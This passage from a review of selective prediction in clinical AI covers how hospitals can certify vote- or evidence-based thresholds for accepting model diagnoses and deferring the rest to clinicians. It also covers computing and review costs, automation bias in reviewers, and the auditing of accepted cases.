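| Seven common acute conditions | 551 | 84.0% | 98.91% | 98.91% |
| Acute abdominal pain | 599 | 81.5% | 96.67% | 99.00% |
| Cross-specialty cases | 274 | 48.2% | 55.47% | 63.11% |

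The 63.11% comes from the 225 cross-specialty cases with five complete runs. Among the common acute conditions, the half of cases accepted using the evidence score contained only 3 of the model's 88 errors. The model was right on about 69% of the other half, which was deferred to clinicians. If clinicians were right on 90% of those cases, system accuracy would be about 94%, ten points higher than the model's alone.

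Simpler scores from a single run did worse. Ranking the acute cases by the token probability of the diagnosis gave 89.8% accuracy in the top half. When the model stated a probability directly, it gave either 0.95 or 1.0 for more than 60% of cases. Coverage at 98% selective accuracy then ranged from 40% to 60%, depending on how the software broke the resulting ties.

### How often the simulated hospital could accept anything

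Qiu and colleagues then simulated the decision a hospital would face before using the system. They drew a random set of local cases, fixed the threshold at the score that accepted half of them, and required strong evidence that at least 95% of accepted diagnoses were correct. If the single-run score failed, the hospital tried five-run consistency, and if that also failed, it deferred every case. The researchers used the remaining cases as the test and repeated the procedure 200 times.

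| Cohort and target | Local cases | Single run passed | Five runs passed | Every case deferred | Passed but missed the target on test cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common acute conditions, 95% | 300 | 98% | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| Acute abdominal pain, 95% | 300 | 17.5% | 82% | 0.5% | 3.5% |
| Cross-specialty, 90% | 150 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Liver cancer, complete records, 95% | 120 | 28% | 0% | 72% | 0% |

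The liver result depended heavily on the number of labelled cases. The top half of that cohort was 98.9% correct, with one error among 91 accepted cases. But each local set supplied only 60 accepted cases, and a set of that size can pass only if it contains no errors. The simulated hospital therefore usually had to defer every case if its local set included the one error.

Qiu and colleagues used the Wilson lower bound, an approximation slightly more lenient than the exact test. With no errors among m accepted cases, the bound is m/(m + 2.71), so 52 cases are enough to meet a 95% target, while the exact test requires 59. If the true error rate were exactly 5%, a run of 52 correct cases would still occur about 7% of the time. Trying two methods on the same local set gives two chances to pass by luck, and a stricter version that corrects for this requires 73 error-free cases.

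Loosening the standard of evidence was dangerous. When the researchers accepted about 84% confidence instead of 95% and removed the radiologists' conclusions from the liver records, the system passed in 22.5% of trials and missed the target on the test cases every time. Raising the target to 98% led the simulated hospital to defer every case in 85.5% of trials on the acute conditions and 88.5% on abdominal pain, mainly because that target leaves almost no room for error in 150 accepted cases.

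These figures come from testing on records before use, and the 200 trials reuse the same cases, so they are much less informative than trials at 200 hospitals would be. The two acute cohorts come from the same American hospital database and share 88 admissions. Qwen3.5-4B judged its own diagnoses, although a larger model agreed with its judgments in 99.5% of the common acute cases.

### Which errors repetition repaired

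Repetition helped most with abdominal pain because many of the errors there did not recur consistently between runs. In one case, all five runs obtained the same ultrasound report, with gallstones and a little fluid around the gallbladder but no thickening of its wall. The first run diagnosed biliary colic, a temporary blockage by a gallstone. The other four correctly diagnosed acute cholecystitis, an inflammation of the gallbladder, and outvoted the first. The evidence score was high, at 0.853, because the evidence was sufficient. The score does not depend on the diagnosis, so it could not show that the first run had misread the evidence.

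In the cross-specialty cases, the model often could not reach the right diagnosis. It was wrong in all five runs on 31 of the 225 cases, and gave five different wrong diagnoses on 23 of those 31. For one patient with tuberculosis of the central nervous system, the model found a positive tuberculosis test in the spinal fluid in three runs but named another disease, and in the other two it never ordered the test. Such a case can at least be sent to a clinician if the runs disagree.

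A stronger model helped more than repetition did. With the evidence score unchanged, accuracy in the top half of cases rose from 55% to 81% when a 27-billion-parameter model conducted the consultations, and to 86% with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Neither model reached 95% even when the system accepted only the top fifth of cases. The hospital would need a better model or a narrower range of patients before it could accept any cases at that accuracy.

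The researchers deliberately removed evidence from the liver records. With complete records, 98.9% of classifications in the top half by evidence score were correct. Removing the radiologists' written conclusions lowered this to 94.5%, and removing all imaging reports lowered it to 84.6%. Several of the accepted errors recurred across five runs because every run used the same incomplete record.

The high score with complete records is also less impressive because the model's overall accuracy was no better than that of a simple rule that searched the imaging reports for cancer terms. All the accepted patients had hepatocellular carcinoma, the more common of the two cancers, which made up 86% of the cohort. Without the imaging, the model's most trusted diagnoses were slightly less accurate than diagnosing every patient with hepatocellular carcinoma.

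### When the mix of patients changes

A certified rule can fail without any change in the model. Suppose a system accepts 60% of cases of a common disease and 30% of cases of a rarer one, and that 1% and 30% of these accepted labels are wrong. If the rarer disease makes up 14% of patients, selective error is

(0.86 × 0.60 × 0.01 + 0.14 × 0.30 × 0.30) / (0.86 × 0.60 + 0.14 × 0.30) = 3.2%.

If its share rises to 37%, the same calculation gives 7.6%. The rule then no longer meets the 5% limit, even though the model performs as before on each disease.

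Qiu and colleagues found this pattern when they added 333 patients to the liver cohort. The share with intrahepatic cholangiocarcinoma, a cancer of the bile ducts inside the liver, rose from 14% to 37%, and accuracy in the top half fell from 98.9% to 88.3%, even with complete records. In simulated cohorts, accuracy in the top half approached or fell below 95% once the share of patients with this cancer reached 20%. The cancer normally accounts for 10% to 15% of primary liver cancers, so the share at a specialist centre that receives difficult referrals could easily exceed the safe range.

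Repeating the local test would detect such a change, but only with new labels. A fall in coverage can give an earlier warning, and the hospital can measure it without knowing the correct diagnoses. In the invented example, coverage falls from 56% to 49%. Stable coverage would not prove that the mix had stayed the same, so the hospital would still need clinicians to label a regular sample of accepted cases.

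### Computing cost

Qiu and colleagues measured cost as the number of complete consultations for each correctly accepted case. If each case takes k runs, this is

k / (coverage × selective accuracy).

With a target of 95% correct on the common acute conditions, five-run consistency took 6.84 runs per correctly accepted case, and the single-run evidence score took 1.34. With a 98% target, they took 8.30 and 1.71. Both methods correctly accepted about three quarters of all cases at the 95% target, so the difference comes almost entirely from running each consultation five times instead of once.

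One consultation took about four minutes when the computer handled cases one at a time, and the evidence score added less than a second. At this rate, checking consistency across five runs for 100 patients a day would take about 33 hours, and a single run for each patient would take 6.6 hours. Processing cases in parallel shortens both times. The researchers recommend repeated runs only when the history and test results are already complete. In a live clinic, they would send the case straight to a clinician if the single-run method had failed its test.

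These costs leave out clinicians' time, which could easily matter more. If a run costs $0.05 and a review costs $10, four extra runs add $0.20 per case, which is recovered if they raise coverage by two percentage points at the same selective error. On abdominal pain, the single-run score usually failed the 95% test, so the alternative to five runs was usually to review every case. A classifier that answers with one word costs even less to repeat than a ten-round consultation.

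### Stopping early

Adaptive sampling saves computation by drawing further samples only while they could change the decision. If the clinic only needs the majority of five votes in a two-class task, it can stop as soon as one label has three votes. In the worked example with 1,000 cases, this cuts the average number of samples per case from 5 to 3.3 without changing any label.

Stopping early saves less computing when cases can be deferred to clinicians. If the rule accepts only unanimous votes, the clinic can stop sampling at the first disagreement, because the case will go to a clinician anyway. But most cases are clear, and these still need all five samples to confirm that the vote is unanimous. The table compares this rule with a looser one on the same 1,000 cases.

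| Rule | Average samples per case | Coverage | Selective accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draw five, accept if all agree | 5.0 | 72.8% | 89.1% |
| Same rule, stop at the first disagreement | 4.4 | 72.8% | 89.1% |
| Accept if the first three agree, stop at the first disagreement | 2.9 | 80.1% | 87.7% |

The looser rule uses 43% fewer samples than always drawing five and defers 199 cases instead of 272, but it accepts about 99 wrong labels instead of 79. If clinicians are right on 95% of deferred cases, system accuracy falls from 90.7% to 89.1%. A clinic should use its chosen stopping rule on its local labelled cases too. A 3–0 vote that ended the sampling is weaker evidence than a 5–0 vote, so the two need separate error rates.

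Qiu and colleagues also tried a two-stage version that ran the same model more times on some cases. They dropped it because it did not meet the standard they had set relative to five-run consistency on abdominal pain, and it improved accuracy on the liver cases by at most 0.14 percentage points.

### Sending uncertain cases to a second model

A hospital could also pass uncertain cases to a different model before involving a clinician. *L2D-Clinical* (Kondadadi and Ortega, 2026) tested this with BERT classifiers, small language models trained for one task. A separate program used BERT's uncertainty and features of the text to estimate whether BERT was likely to be wrong. If so, GPT-5-nano supplied the label.

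One task was to find sentences that described a harmful drug reaction. BERT had an F1 score of 0.911 and GPT-5-nano 0.765, but passing 7% of sentences to GPT-5-nano raised the score to 0.928. GPT-5-nano helped despite its lower score because it found 95% of the reactions, compared with BERT's 88%. Passing a random 7% lowered the score to 0.903. The other task was to classify the outcome of treatments in hospital discharge summaries. BERT scored 0.887, GPT-5-nano 0.967 and the combination 0.980, with 16.8% of cases passed on.

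The gains are less certain than they appear from the scores. On drug reactions, accuracy rose from 94.8% to 95.8%, or five more correct labels among 500, and GPT-5-nano mislabelled some cases that BERT had labelled correctly. For the treatment outcomes, the reference labels came from two other large language models, and the researchers kept only cases on which those two agreed. This probably removed many difficult cases and favoured GPT-5-nano, although a human expert checked a sample of 139 labels and confirmed them all.

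Kondadadi and Ortega assumed that a call to GPT-5-nano costs 50 times as much as running BERT. The combined system would then cost 4.4 times as much as BERT alone on drug reactions and 9.4 times as much on treatment outcomes, far less than sending every case to GPT-5-nano.

A second model can also make results worse. Li (2026), in *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model to read articles on clinical trials and decide whether a treatment had raised, lowered or not changed an outcome. The model passed its least confident answers to Gemma 4 31B, a larger general-purpose model that had not been trained for the task.

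| Share of answers passed to the larger model | Combined accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 92.7% |
| 10% | 93.4% |
| 20% | 91.7% |
| 50% | 87.7% |
| All | 87.5% |

The small model's confidence predicted its errors well. It was wrong on 2.6% of the 80% of questions where it was most confident, and on about 26% of the rest. But the larger model was wrong on about 31% of the rest, so passing these questions to it lost more correct answers than it gained. A person who answered 90% of these questions correctly would have raised overall accuracy to about 96%. The larger model also cost about eight times as much, at $2.44 per thousand questions. Before training the small model, Li had decided to release it without a second model, because passing questions on had lowered the accuracy of an earlier version.

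### How review workload grows with the target

*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) estimated how much human review different AI systems would need to reach a given overall accuracy. The researchers tested 16 systems on 750 audits of patient records. One audit, for example, asked whether a patient in intensive care had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each system answered yes or no, or chose one of two labels for cases the record could not settle, and stated its confidence. The researchers chose a confidence threshold on half the cases and tested it on the other half, assuming human reviewers would be right 90% of the time.

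GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 had similar accuracy on the cases used to set thresholds, at 72.8% and 72.5%. To qualify for a target of 76%, however, GPT-5.4 had to send 39.2% of cases for review, compared with 29.6% for Sonnet 5. Sonnet 5's confidence separated right from wrong answers better, with an AUROC of 0.68 compared with 0.60 for GPT-5.4.

The first reviews add the most correct answers. Under its chosen rule, Sonnet 5 was right on about 84% of the test cases it accepted. If its overall accuracy was the same as before, it was right on roughly 46% of those it sent for review. Reviewing 100 of these uncertain cases would then add about 44 correct answers, compared with about six from reviewing 100 typical accepted cases.

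For a target of 85%, every system had to send more than 90% of cases for review. This sharp rise is largely due to the study's design, because Chatrath and colleagues required an estimated accuracy five points above the target to allow for luck in choosing a threshold. For an 85% target, the estimate had to reach 90%, the assumed accuracy of the reviewers, so accepting almost any case without review pulled it too low. Even at the 76% target, Sonnet 5's rule reached an estimated accuracy of 85.6% on the test cases with less than a third of them reviewed. The margin was still useful, since 95% of the chosen thresholds qualified with it and only 46% without it.

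Systems that used few distinct confidence values allowed little choice in how many cases to send for review. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five, and no threshold short of full review met the requirement for a 76% accuracy target. Qwen 3.7 Plus was the best of all the systems at ranking its answers, but its nearest usable threshold sent 61.9% of cases for review and gave much higher accuracy than the target required. Vote shares from a small number of samples have the same limitation.

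The workload figures also depend on how accurate the reviewers are. Chatrath and colleagues calculated the lowest reviewer accuracy at which each rule would still qualify for the 76% target. It was 67.7% for Sonnet 5 and 80.5% for GPT-5.4, but the study did not measure how accurate human reviewers would be on the cases these systems sent them.

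## What clinicians do with deferred and accepted cases

Every estimate of system accuracy depends on how well clinicians decide the deferred cases. Chatrath and colleagues assumed reviewers would be right 90% of the time, and Zhou and Li assumed they would always be right. In *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026), which compared language models with physicians on patient messages, clinicians averaged 83% accuracy on one set of messages and 85% on another when the messages had an uncertain tone. If reviewers were right on 83% of the messages that Zhou and Li's most accurate pair of models deferred, system accuracy would fall from 74% to 68%.

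Even 83% may be too high, because those figures cover all the messages, not just the difficult ones. Zhou and Li warn that real reviewers may be less consistent than they assumed, since the messages sent for review are ambiguous more often.

### Cases that also divide clinicians

*Artificial Intelligence for American Society of Anesthesiologists Physical Status Classification* (Soerensen, Froeslev-Friis and colleagues, 2026) compared models with clinicians on a scale that describes how ill a patient is before an operation. Anaesthetists in Denmark, England and India (228 in total) chose a class from I to IV for each of 20 written cases, and their most common choice served as the reference. Four models classified each case nine times. The last column shows how many cases a clinic would defer if it accepted only unanimous labels.

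| Model | Most common class matched the reference | Same class in all nine runs | Deferred under a unanimity rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.2 Plus | 18 of 20 | 18 of 20 | 2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 17 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 1 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 17 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 0 |
| Perplexity AI Pro | 15 of 20 | 14 of 20 | 6 |

The models mostly differed from the reference on cases where the anaesthetists had also disagreed with each other. On seven of the 20 cases, fewer than 55% of the anaesthetists chose the most common class. A randomly chosen anaesthetist reviewing one of these cases would match the reference at most slightly more than half the time. A more senior reviewer might not help. Soerensen and colleagues cite a German study of 684 surgical patients in which agreement on the class did not differ significantly between junior and senior anaesthetists.

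Repeated sampling would also have missed some of the disputed cases. The researchers highlight three cases on which models disagreed with the reference in all nine runs. Claude gave each case the same class in every run, so a unanimity rule would have accepted all 20 of its labels, including the three that differed from the reference.

Another possible signal in the study was a request for more information or a physical examination, which both models and clinicians could make while still choosing a class. Gemini, ChatGPT and Perplexity made such requests in some borderline cases, but Claude gave definite classes without them. The study used only 20 cases, all written by the researchers, so it cannot show how often this would happen with real patients.

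Some clinical questions have no single right answer. Landon, Savage and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Large Language Model Recommendations in Challenging Inpatient Management Scenarios*, put four such questions to six models, five times each. One question was whether to restart a blood thinner in a patient just treated for a bleeding ulcer. Models changed their recommendation in up to 40% of runs, which is the maximum possible with five yes-or-no answers, because at least three must be the same.

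Over five runs each, 12 of the 24 combinations of model and question produced a unanimous vote, six split 4–1 and six split 3–2. A unanimity rule would have accepted half of the recommendations, including some that contradicted each other. In all five runs, Claude 3.7 Sonnet advised against restarting the blood thinner, while OpenEvidence, a model specialised in medical literature, advised restarting it. These models date from early 2025, and newer ones may vary less, but greater consistency would not show which recommendation was better.

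### Accuracy when experts disagree

When the reference label is a majority opinion, accuracy means agreement with that majority. Suppose 55% of clinicians would choose class II on every deferred case and 45% would choose class III. A model that always chose class II would score 100% on these cases, while a clinician picked at random would score 55% on average. Deferral would appear to make the system much worse, even though nobody had shown that the clinicians who chose class III were wrong.

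One alternative is to give each label credit equal to the share of clinicians who would choose it. The model would then score 55%, and a randomly chosen clinician would score 0.55² + 0.45², or 50.5%. The gap between them shrinks from 45 points to 4.5. This method avoids treating a narrow majority as certain, though it also does not identify the correct class.

Later outcomes, such as a biopsy result, can settle some disagreements about diagnosis. They help less in choosing between two reasonable treatments, because one patient's outcome does not show what would have happened under the other treatment. Deferring such a case can still be worthwhile, because a clinician can examine the patient and ask which risks matter most to them. A clinic should report these cases separately from cases where experts largely agree, because accuracy means something different for each group.

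### How clinicians respond to deferral

Most simulations also assume that clinicians decide a deferred case as they would have without a model. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested this with 259 clinicians in nine US states. The cases described patients in hospital with acute respiratory failure. Three common causes of this condition are pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, which can occur in any combination and need different treatments.

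Every clinician first treated three patients without a model. For the next six, the researchers randomly assigned clinicians to see either all of the model's predictions or only some, with the message "the model defers to you" in place of the rest. The researchers used the known diagnoses to decide which predictions to withhold, so they could study clinicians' reactions separately from the quality of a confidence score. About 11% of the withheld predictions were correct. The table covers only the conditions the researchers had selected for withholding.

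| What clinicians saw | Correct treatment decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| All predictions, including wrong ones | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| Deferral message instead of the prediction | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Withholding the predictions brought unneeded treatments back to about their original level but left missed treatments as common as when clinicians saw the wrong predictions. The increase in missed treatments over the baseline was statistically significant, but the fall in overall accuracy from 62% to 55% was not.

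Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have read deferral as a sign that the condition was absent, even though each clinician in the deferral group first had to confirm that the deferral message did not indicate whether the condition was present. Clinicians also saw the model's predictions for other conditions in the same patient, which may have drawn their attention away from the deferred condition. In an exploratory comparison, missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used a clinical decision support tool and by 2 points among those who had. Training might therefore help, although the experienced group also differed in age, sex and profession.

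*OmniMed-Jev* (2026) cites this experiment as evidence that deferral moves errors without removing them. The results support a narrower conclusion, since deferral did remove the extra unneeded treatments. The comparison with no model is also imperfect, because the three cases without a model always came first, and practice or tiredness may have affected later decisions. In ordinary triage, a model has only one label to withhold, so no other predictions can distract the reviewer. The experiment applies more directly to systems that check one record for several findings and defer only some of them.

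### Whether reviewers should see the model's answer

Showing the model's answer with a deferred case can mislead the reviewer. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial by Qazi and colleagues, measured the effect of wrong advice on 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using and checking AI. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the recommendations for three of the cases contained deliberate errors.

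Physicians given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given the flawed set scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, scores on those cases fell by about 28 points on average. About 70% of participants consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician, which summarises medical research for doctors, so the effect on those who read the wrong advice may have been larger.

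The trial compared flawed advice with good advice, so it does not show how the physicians would have performed without a model. But it suggests that training alone will not protect reviewers from a wrong answer. Deferral also makes wrong answers more common among the cases reviewers see. In the worked example of 1,000 cases, the majority label was wrong on 31% of deferred cases and 11% of accepted ones.

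Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, tested different ways of presenting a deferred case. They asked 198 members of the public whether photographs from automatic wildlife cameras contained an animal. The researchers chose 80 photographs that a model had deferred, so that the model's answers were right on exactly half. Each participant saw 20 photographs under each of four conditions. The table shows how often participants were right; the figures in the last column are calculated from the averages in the paper.

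| | Model's answer hidden | Model's answer shown |
|---|---|---|
| Participant not told of the deferral | 58.4% | about 56.5% |
| Participant told of the deferral | 61.9% | about 59% |

Participants did best when they were told only that the model had deferred. The researchers think the message may have made them concentrate harder. Without that message, seeing a correct answer raised accuracy by 5.1 points and seeing a wrong one lowered it by 8.7. At those rates, showing the answer would help only if the model were right on more than 63% of deferred cases. In the full collection of photographs, it was right on about 58% of those it deferred.

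A clinic should not adopt the 63% figure, because clinicians may react differently from members of the public looking at wildlife photographs. It could instead measure the same two effects with its own staff. The experiment's findings on deferral messages also differ from those of Jabbour and colleagues, which is another reason to test the exact wording and screen that clinicians will use.

The timing of the answer may matter as much as its content. In the pilot by Strong and colleagues, participants made their own judgement before they saw the model's arguments, and the arguments improved every participant's accuracy. *Should I stay or should I show?* (2026) describes a large experiment by Noti and Chen on predicting risk before a criminal trial. Their system took a person's first estimate and showed the algorithm's score only when it predicted that the score would be more accurate than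 the estimate. People made better predictions this way than when they always saw the score.

None of these experiments tested the effect of showing reviewers how the model's votes split. A reviewer who saw a 3–2 vote between urgent review and a routine visit would know which distinction to examine, but also which answer the model gave more often. The software could list the two categories without the counts. It could also use the split to order the queue, so that a message with some votes for emergency referral reaches a clinician first. Until someone tests these options, the most cautious design is to show only that the model deferred, record the clinician's decision, and then show the model's answers so the clinician can reconsider.

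### Learning where clinicians are more accurate

Vote share measures how consistent the model is, but deferral helps only where a clinician does better than the model. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) describes CoDoC, an earlier system for medical images that learns from past cases when to defer. For training, it needs only the existing image model's confidence score, the clinician's reading and the true result for each case. CoDoC estimates how accurate the model and the clinicians are at each score, then defers in the range where the clinicians do better. It smooths these estimates because a small set of cases may contain few patients with the disease.

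The researchers tested CoDoC on breast X-rays from 25,856 women in the UK, 414 of whom had biopsy-confirmed cancer within 39 months. In the UK, two readers normally examine each X-ray, with a third opinion if necessary. Using that procedure only for the cases CoDoC deferred reduced false positives by 25% without missing more cancers. It also cut the average number of readings per case from 2.1 to 0.7.

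The researchers also applied CoDoC to five commercial systems that screen chest X-rays for tuberculosis, using data from Bangladesh. It reduced false positives by 5% to 15% for three of them but did not improve the other two, which were much more accurate than the radiologists. To test whether a better rule might have worked, the researchers let the software use up to ten separate deferral ranges and tune them on the test cases themselves. Even with this unfair advantage, deferral brought almost no improvement.

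A clinic using repeated samples could run a simple version of this check by having clinicians label the threshold-setting cases without seeing the model's answers, then comparing their accuracy with the majority label's at each level of agreement. In the worked example, the majority label is right in about 60% of cases with 3–2 votes and 76% of those with 4–1 votes. If clinicians were right in 70% of the 3–2 cases and 75% of the 4–1 cases, deferring the 3–2 cases would improve accuracy, but deferring the 4–1 cases would not.

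CoDoC's results all come from past readings by clinicians who did not know that a system had deferred the case to them. The results therefore rely on the assumption that Jabbour and colleagues later questioned. In *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare*, Dvijotham and Cemgil (2023) describe the research as purely theoretical and say that healthcare providers will need to understand how clinicians interact with such systems.

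### Workload and habitual approval

Coverage overstates the time a clinic saves if deferred cases take longer than the rest. In the worked example, a unanimity rule accepts 73% of cases. Suppose each deferred case takes a clinician ten minutes, with or without the system, and each accepted case would have taken five. For every 100 cases, the clinic then saves 365 of 635 minutes, or 57% of its time instead of 73%. Clinicians in the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues rated cases as slightly harder when the model deferred, but difficulty ratings do not measure time.

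Savings can also be small in practice. *AI clinician collaboration via disagreement prediction* (2023) used data from a deployed chest X-ray aid, with which radiologists disagreed 6.5% of the time on average. The paper estimated that a system for predicting these disagreements would reduce clinicians' burden by 4.8%, after accounting for second readings of some urgent findings.

The saving shrinks further if a clinician has to approve every accepted label. Under the unanimity rule, 79 of the 728 accepted labels are wrong, so a reviewer sees about eight correct labels for each error and may start approving labels out of habit. If reviewers caught a quarter of the errors, the clinic would pay for 728 approvals to correct about 20 labels. They might also change some correct labels.

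*Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) discusses a study of language-model advice in 16 primary-care clinics in Kenya. The advice matched local guidelines in 99% of cases, but according to the paper, clinicians did not reliably catch the harmful failures that remained. This evidence is indirect because the system did not sort cases by agreement.

Clinicians can also reject good advice. Medical Economics, a magazine for doctors, cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies in which teams of physicians and AI did no better than the AI alone. It gives experts' distrust of algorithms and a loss of skill among doctors who rely on them as possible reasons. A loss of skill would matter especially for deferral, because a clinic could come to overestimate its reviewers' accuracy after they stopped handling routine cases.

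### Auditing accepted cases

When the model gives the same wrong label every time, the case never reaches the review queue, so clinicians need to check a random sample of accepted cases for as long as the clinic uses the system. These checks find rare errors slowly. If 1% of the accepted "not an emergency" labels are wrong, a weekly audit of 50 such labels has only about a 40% chance of finding at least one error. Over six weeks, the chance rises to about 95%. A clinic can find some errors sooner by checking which patients later went to an emergency department, although it will miss those who went elsewhere or recovered without help.

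Auditors should not see the model's label before they decide, since it could influence them just as it influences other reviewers. The clinic could hide it by mixing audit cases into the queue of deferred cases without marking which are which. It could then compare clinicians' accuracy on the two kinds of case without the deferral itself influencing their decisions. However, reviewers would lose any benefit of knowing that a case is difficult.

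A single auditor may also be less accurate than the system, as the radiologists were in the tuberculosis study. The clinic would then record many correct labels as errors. A second clinician who judged each apparent error without knowing the first decision would catch some of these mistakes, and later test results could settle others.

### Evidence from live use

A search of the preprint server arXiv found no prospective trial in which disagreement among a language model's samples decided which cases went to clinicians. The search did not cover news reports or the wider web, so a trial may have been published elsewhere, or a hospital may already use the method. Recent research on related systems still relies on existing records. In a test on held-out data, for example, *ConfTriage* (2026) used a language model to assess the risk that a lung nodule was cancerous and handled 76.5% of cases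 without its specialist, which was another AI model.

Zhou and Li say prospective validation is necessary before anyone claims that such a system is safe or reduces workload. A useful trial would randomly assign messages or clinics to either ordinary triage or the deferral system, and follow up all patients in the same way, including those whose labels the system accepted. Without that follow-up, the trial would miss errors that no clinician had seen. The trial would also need to record how long reviews took and what reviewers saw on the screen.

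Such a trial would have to be large, because emergencies are rare. Suppose that 2% of messages are emergencies, that ordinary triage misses 10% of them and that the new system misses 5%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, a trial would need about 430 emergencies, and therefore more than 21,000 messages, in each group. Assigning whole clinics instead of individual messages would increase the number, because messages from the same clinic tend to have similar results.
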